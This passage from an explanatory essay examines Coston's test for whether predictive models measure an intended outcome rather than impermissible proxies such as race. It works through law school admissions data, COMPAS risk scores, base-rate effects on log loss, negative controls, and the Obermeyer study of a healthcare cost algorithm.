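| B | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 3 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 2 |
| D | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 3 |
| E | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 3 |

The average rank of chronic pain is 2.8, compared with an expected 2 if the outcomes were interchangeable. Five people can have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of ranks, and only six of them average 2.8 or more. The p-value is therefore 6/243, or about 0.025, and the model passes the test.

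Without person A, the average rank would be 2.75 and the p-value 5/81, or about 0.062. The same model would no longer pass, only because there were fewer data. The test limits how often a bad model passes but not how often a good one fails, so Coston treats a failure as inconclusive. Coston recommends collecting more evaluation data and, if the model still fails, reconsidering the label and the task. Coston warns against adjusting the model until it passes.

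Averaging the ranks can also let a bad model pass. Suppose there are three permissible proxies and the impermissible one always has the third-smallest loss of the four. Its average rank is 3, above the 2.5 expected by chance, so with enough people the model passes. Yet the model predicts the impermissible proxy better than one of the permissible ones, which Coston's definition rules out. We could avoid this by comparing the impermissible proxy with each permissible one separately and requiring the model to pass every test.

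### Law school admissions

Coston's first application uses data from the Law School Admission Council. A logistic regression used applicants' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year law school grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam, and the impermissible ones were race (white or non-white) and gender.

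Coston also trained two models with a method meant to hide race or gender. The main network learns to predict grades while a second network learns to predict that attribute from the main network's internal numbers. Training penalizes the main network when the second network predicts correctly. The table shows AUCs.

| Outcome | Standard model | Model trained to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
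| Cumulative grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Bar exam | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Race | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The standard model passed the test for gender, with a p-value near 0. Of the four outcomes, gender had the largest loss for 45.7% of applicants and the smallest for 2.4%. The model trained to hide gender also passed. The standard model failed the test for race, with a p-value near 1, and race had the smallest loss for 91% of applicants. The model trained to hide race also failed. Without recalibration, both models would have passed the test for race.

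### Why rare outcomes look easy to predict

Coston writes that recalibrating for each outcome prevents differences in base rates from distorting the comparison. It does remove one distortion, but another remains. Like accuracy, average loss looks good when nearly everyone has the same answer. For an outcome with base rate p, a model that gives everyone the probability p has an average log loss of

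H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is 0.69 when p is 50% and 0.25 when p is 93%. A model with random scores would therefore have a much lower loss on race than on above-median grades, and fail the test.

When Coston compared race with a single measure of grades, the average loss on race was 0.50 lower. The base rates alone account for about 0.44 of that difference.

The problem is even clearer in another test, where the impermissible proxy was being in the top family income category, which includes about 8% of applicants. The standard model's AUC was 0.54 for income, which is close to guessing, and 0.65 for cumulative grades. Yet the model failed the test because its loss was smaller on income than on grades for 92% of applicants. That is also the share of applicants outside the top income category, so the model could get this result by giving everyone a low probability of being in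 it.

The finding about race still holds for the standard model, because AUC doesn't depend on the base rate and the model's AUC for race, 0.89, is far higher than its AUC for any measure of success. The result for the model trained to hide race is much less certain. Its AUC for race is 0.64, slightly higher than its AUCs for grades and slightly lower than its AUC for the bar exam, so the p-value near 1 overstates how clearly the model fails.

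To check the procedure, Coston treated cumulative grades as impermissible, and the model failed, as it should have. Assigning a label to a randomly chosen 7% of applicants would be a more revealing check. A sound test should pass the standard model against that label, but this one would fail it. Dividing each loss by H(p), the entropy of an outcome with base rate p, would largely solve the problem, because a model with no information about an outcome would then score about 1 whatever the base rate.

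### Risk scores for defendants

Coston's second application uses data from Broward County, Florida, on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The permissible proxy is re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible proxies are being under 25 and being Black. Coston accepts that a tool may use age, but wants to know whether the scores measure any risk beyond youth.

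The scores had an AUC of 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. The p-value was near 1 for age and 0.0255 for race. If race had been the only test, the scores would have passed it at the 0.05 threshold. But running several tests gives a model more chances to pass by luck, so Coston used Holm's correction, which with two tests requires the smaller p-value to be no more than 0.05/2 = 0.025. The p-value for race was 0.0005 too high, and the scores failed both tests.

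The base rates distort the age result too. The published figures are consistent with about 21% of defendants being under 25 and about 45% being re-arrested. Predicting from these rates alone would give losses of 0.51 for age and 0.69 for re-arrest, a gap of about 0.17. Coston reports a smaller gap of 0.14. So the scores improved on this baseline more for re-arrest than for age, and the model failed mainly because relatively few defendants are under 25. The race result doesn't have this problem, since about half of the defendants are Black.

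Even a clear pass on race would have shown only that the scores predict re-arrest better than they predict race. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. A score could predict re-arrest by reflecting how heavily police patrol a defendant's neighbourhood, and it would still pass because nobody had named policing as an impermissible proxy.

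A pass would also apply only to people like those in the data, who all had the opportunity to reoffend. The data leave out defendants who stayed in detention, although the tool is supposed to score them too.

### Traits, methods and negative controls

The test builds on an older method from psychology. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed that researchers check discriminant validity by measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either correlates with measures of other traits, including those made by the same method. The correlations between traits should also follow a similar pattern whichever methods researchers use.

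Measures of different traits that use the same method often correlate more strongly than measures of the same trait that use different methods. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings may have reflected little more than a general impression of each child.

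Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failed test is one for "social intelligence". Its parts on memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated at least as strongly with the matching parts of a mental alertness test, at 0.31 to 0.48. Even parts that didn't match correlated across the two tests at 0.29 to 0.40. The results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait.

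Coston's test compares traits but not measurement methods, so a shared method could help a model pass. Suppose a model's input and its permissible label both come from tweets, while the impermissible proxy is an anxiety questionnaire. The model may predict the label better than the proxy just because the input and the label come from the same text.

The other source of the idea is the negative control, which epidemiologists use to detect bias by repeating an analysis with an outcome that the supposed cause can't affect. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of older people in which those who had a flu vaccine were less likely to go to hospital during the flu season. But the difference was virtually the same before the season began, when the vaccine couldn't have been preventing flu. Healthier people were probably more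 likely to get vaccinated. Testing whether a model can predict from knee X-rays who eats beans is a similar check.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) says that a negative control for an outcome must be unaffected by the supposed cause and open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. An impermissible proxy plays a similar role in Coston's test, but we can't expect a model to fail completely at predicting it. Race and law school grades are correlated in the data, so even a model that measured only academic ability would predict race to some extent.

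A negative control can miss bias if there are too few data, if two biases cancel out, or if the bias that matters doesn't affect the control. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% explained why they expected the control to share the biases of the main analysis. *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates* compared three ways to identify breast cancer patients from their records, using hip fractures and appendicitis as negative controls. Four comparisons for appendicitis had p-values below 0.05, but none did after Holm's correction for 18 tests, and the paper warns against concluding that there was no bias. Similarly, a model that passes Coston's test for gender may still fail it for race.

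### New contexts and simple baselines

Testing a model on separately collected data can reveal whether its performance depends on the original population, place or time. COMPAS, for example, could be tested on data from another county. But if judges there also detain the defendants they consider most dangerous, the new data will be missing the same kind of people. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call this problem "selective labels", because a past decision determines whose outcome anyone can observe.

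Past decisions can also change the outcome itself. If a hospital gives extra care to the patients it expects to become sickest, and the care works, their records will make them look less at risk than they were. A model trained on those records may then give low scores to the patients who most need the care. Testing the model at a second hospital with the same policy wouldn't expose the mistake.

A simple baseline shows how much of a model's performance a few obvious facts could produce. The baseline might use only age and sex or, for medical images, only the hospital, as in the pneumonia study. Coston cites research in which models that predicted re-arrest using only a defendant's age and prior offences did about as well as more complex ones. Prior offences are plainly relevant to the risk of reoffending, so this result doesn't make the complex models illegitimate, but it's hard to argue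 that they have discovered something subtler.

A model and a baseline can perform equally well while relying on different information. Developers can check for this by comparing people whom the baseline can't tell apart. If COMPAS scores still predicted re-arrest among defendants of the same age with similar records, the scores would contain information beyond age and record. This is a more direct test of whether the scores measure anything beyond youth than comparing losses on age and re-arrest.

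### Healthcare cost and health need

These checks might not reveal that the label is wrong. Guerdan and colleagues recommend "outcome cross-validation", in which developers train a model on one label and test it on others that experts consider reasonable measures of the same construct. They also describe the Oracle Test, a thought experiment about what concerns would remain if a model predicted its label perfectly. For example, a perfect predictor of re-arrest would still miss people who commit crimes without being caught.

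*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known example of what a second label can expose. It studied a commercial model that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes are for people with complex health needs, but the model's label was the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The model automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%.

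Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But their health differed. At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. They estimated that closing the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the percentage of automatically selected patients who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

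They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the top 3% of patients chosen by each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
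| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on total costs did reasonably well on the other labels. The group it selected accounted for 87% as much avoidable cost and 71% as much chronic illness as the groups selected by the models trained on those labels. But the Black share of the selected group nearly doubled when the label changed from total costs to chronic conditions, so developers need to compare whom each label selects as well as overall performance.

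Testing the original model against race probably wouldn't have exposed the problem. Its scores put Black patients at the 52nd percentile on average and White patients at the 50th, which corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.52 for race. The model would probably have passed a version of Coston's test that corrected for base rates. But Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.2, so a model that measured illness well would have predicted race better than this one did.

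The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training method. The new label is still only a proxy for need, because a chronic condition doesn't enter the records until a doctor diagnoses it. Patients who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are.
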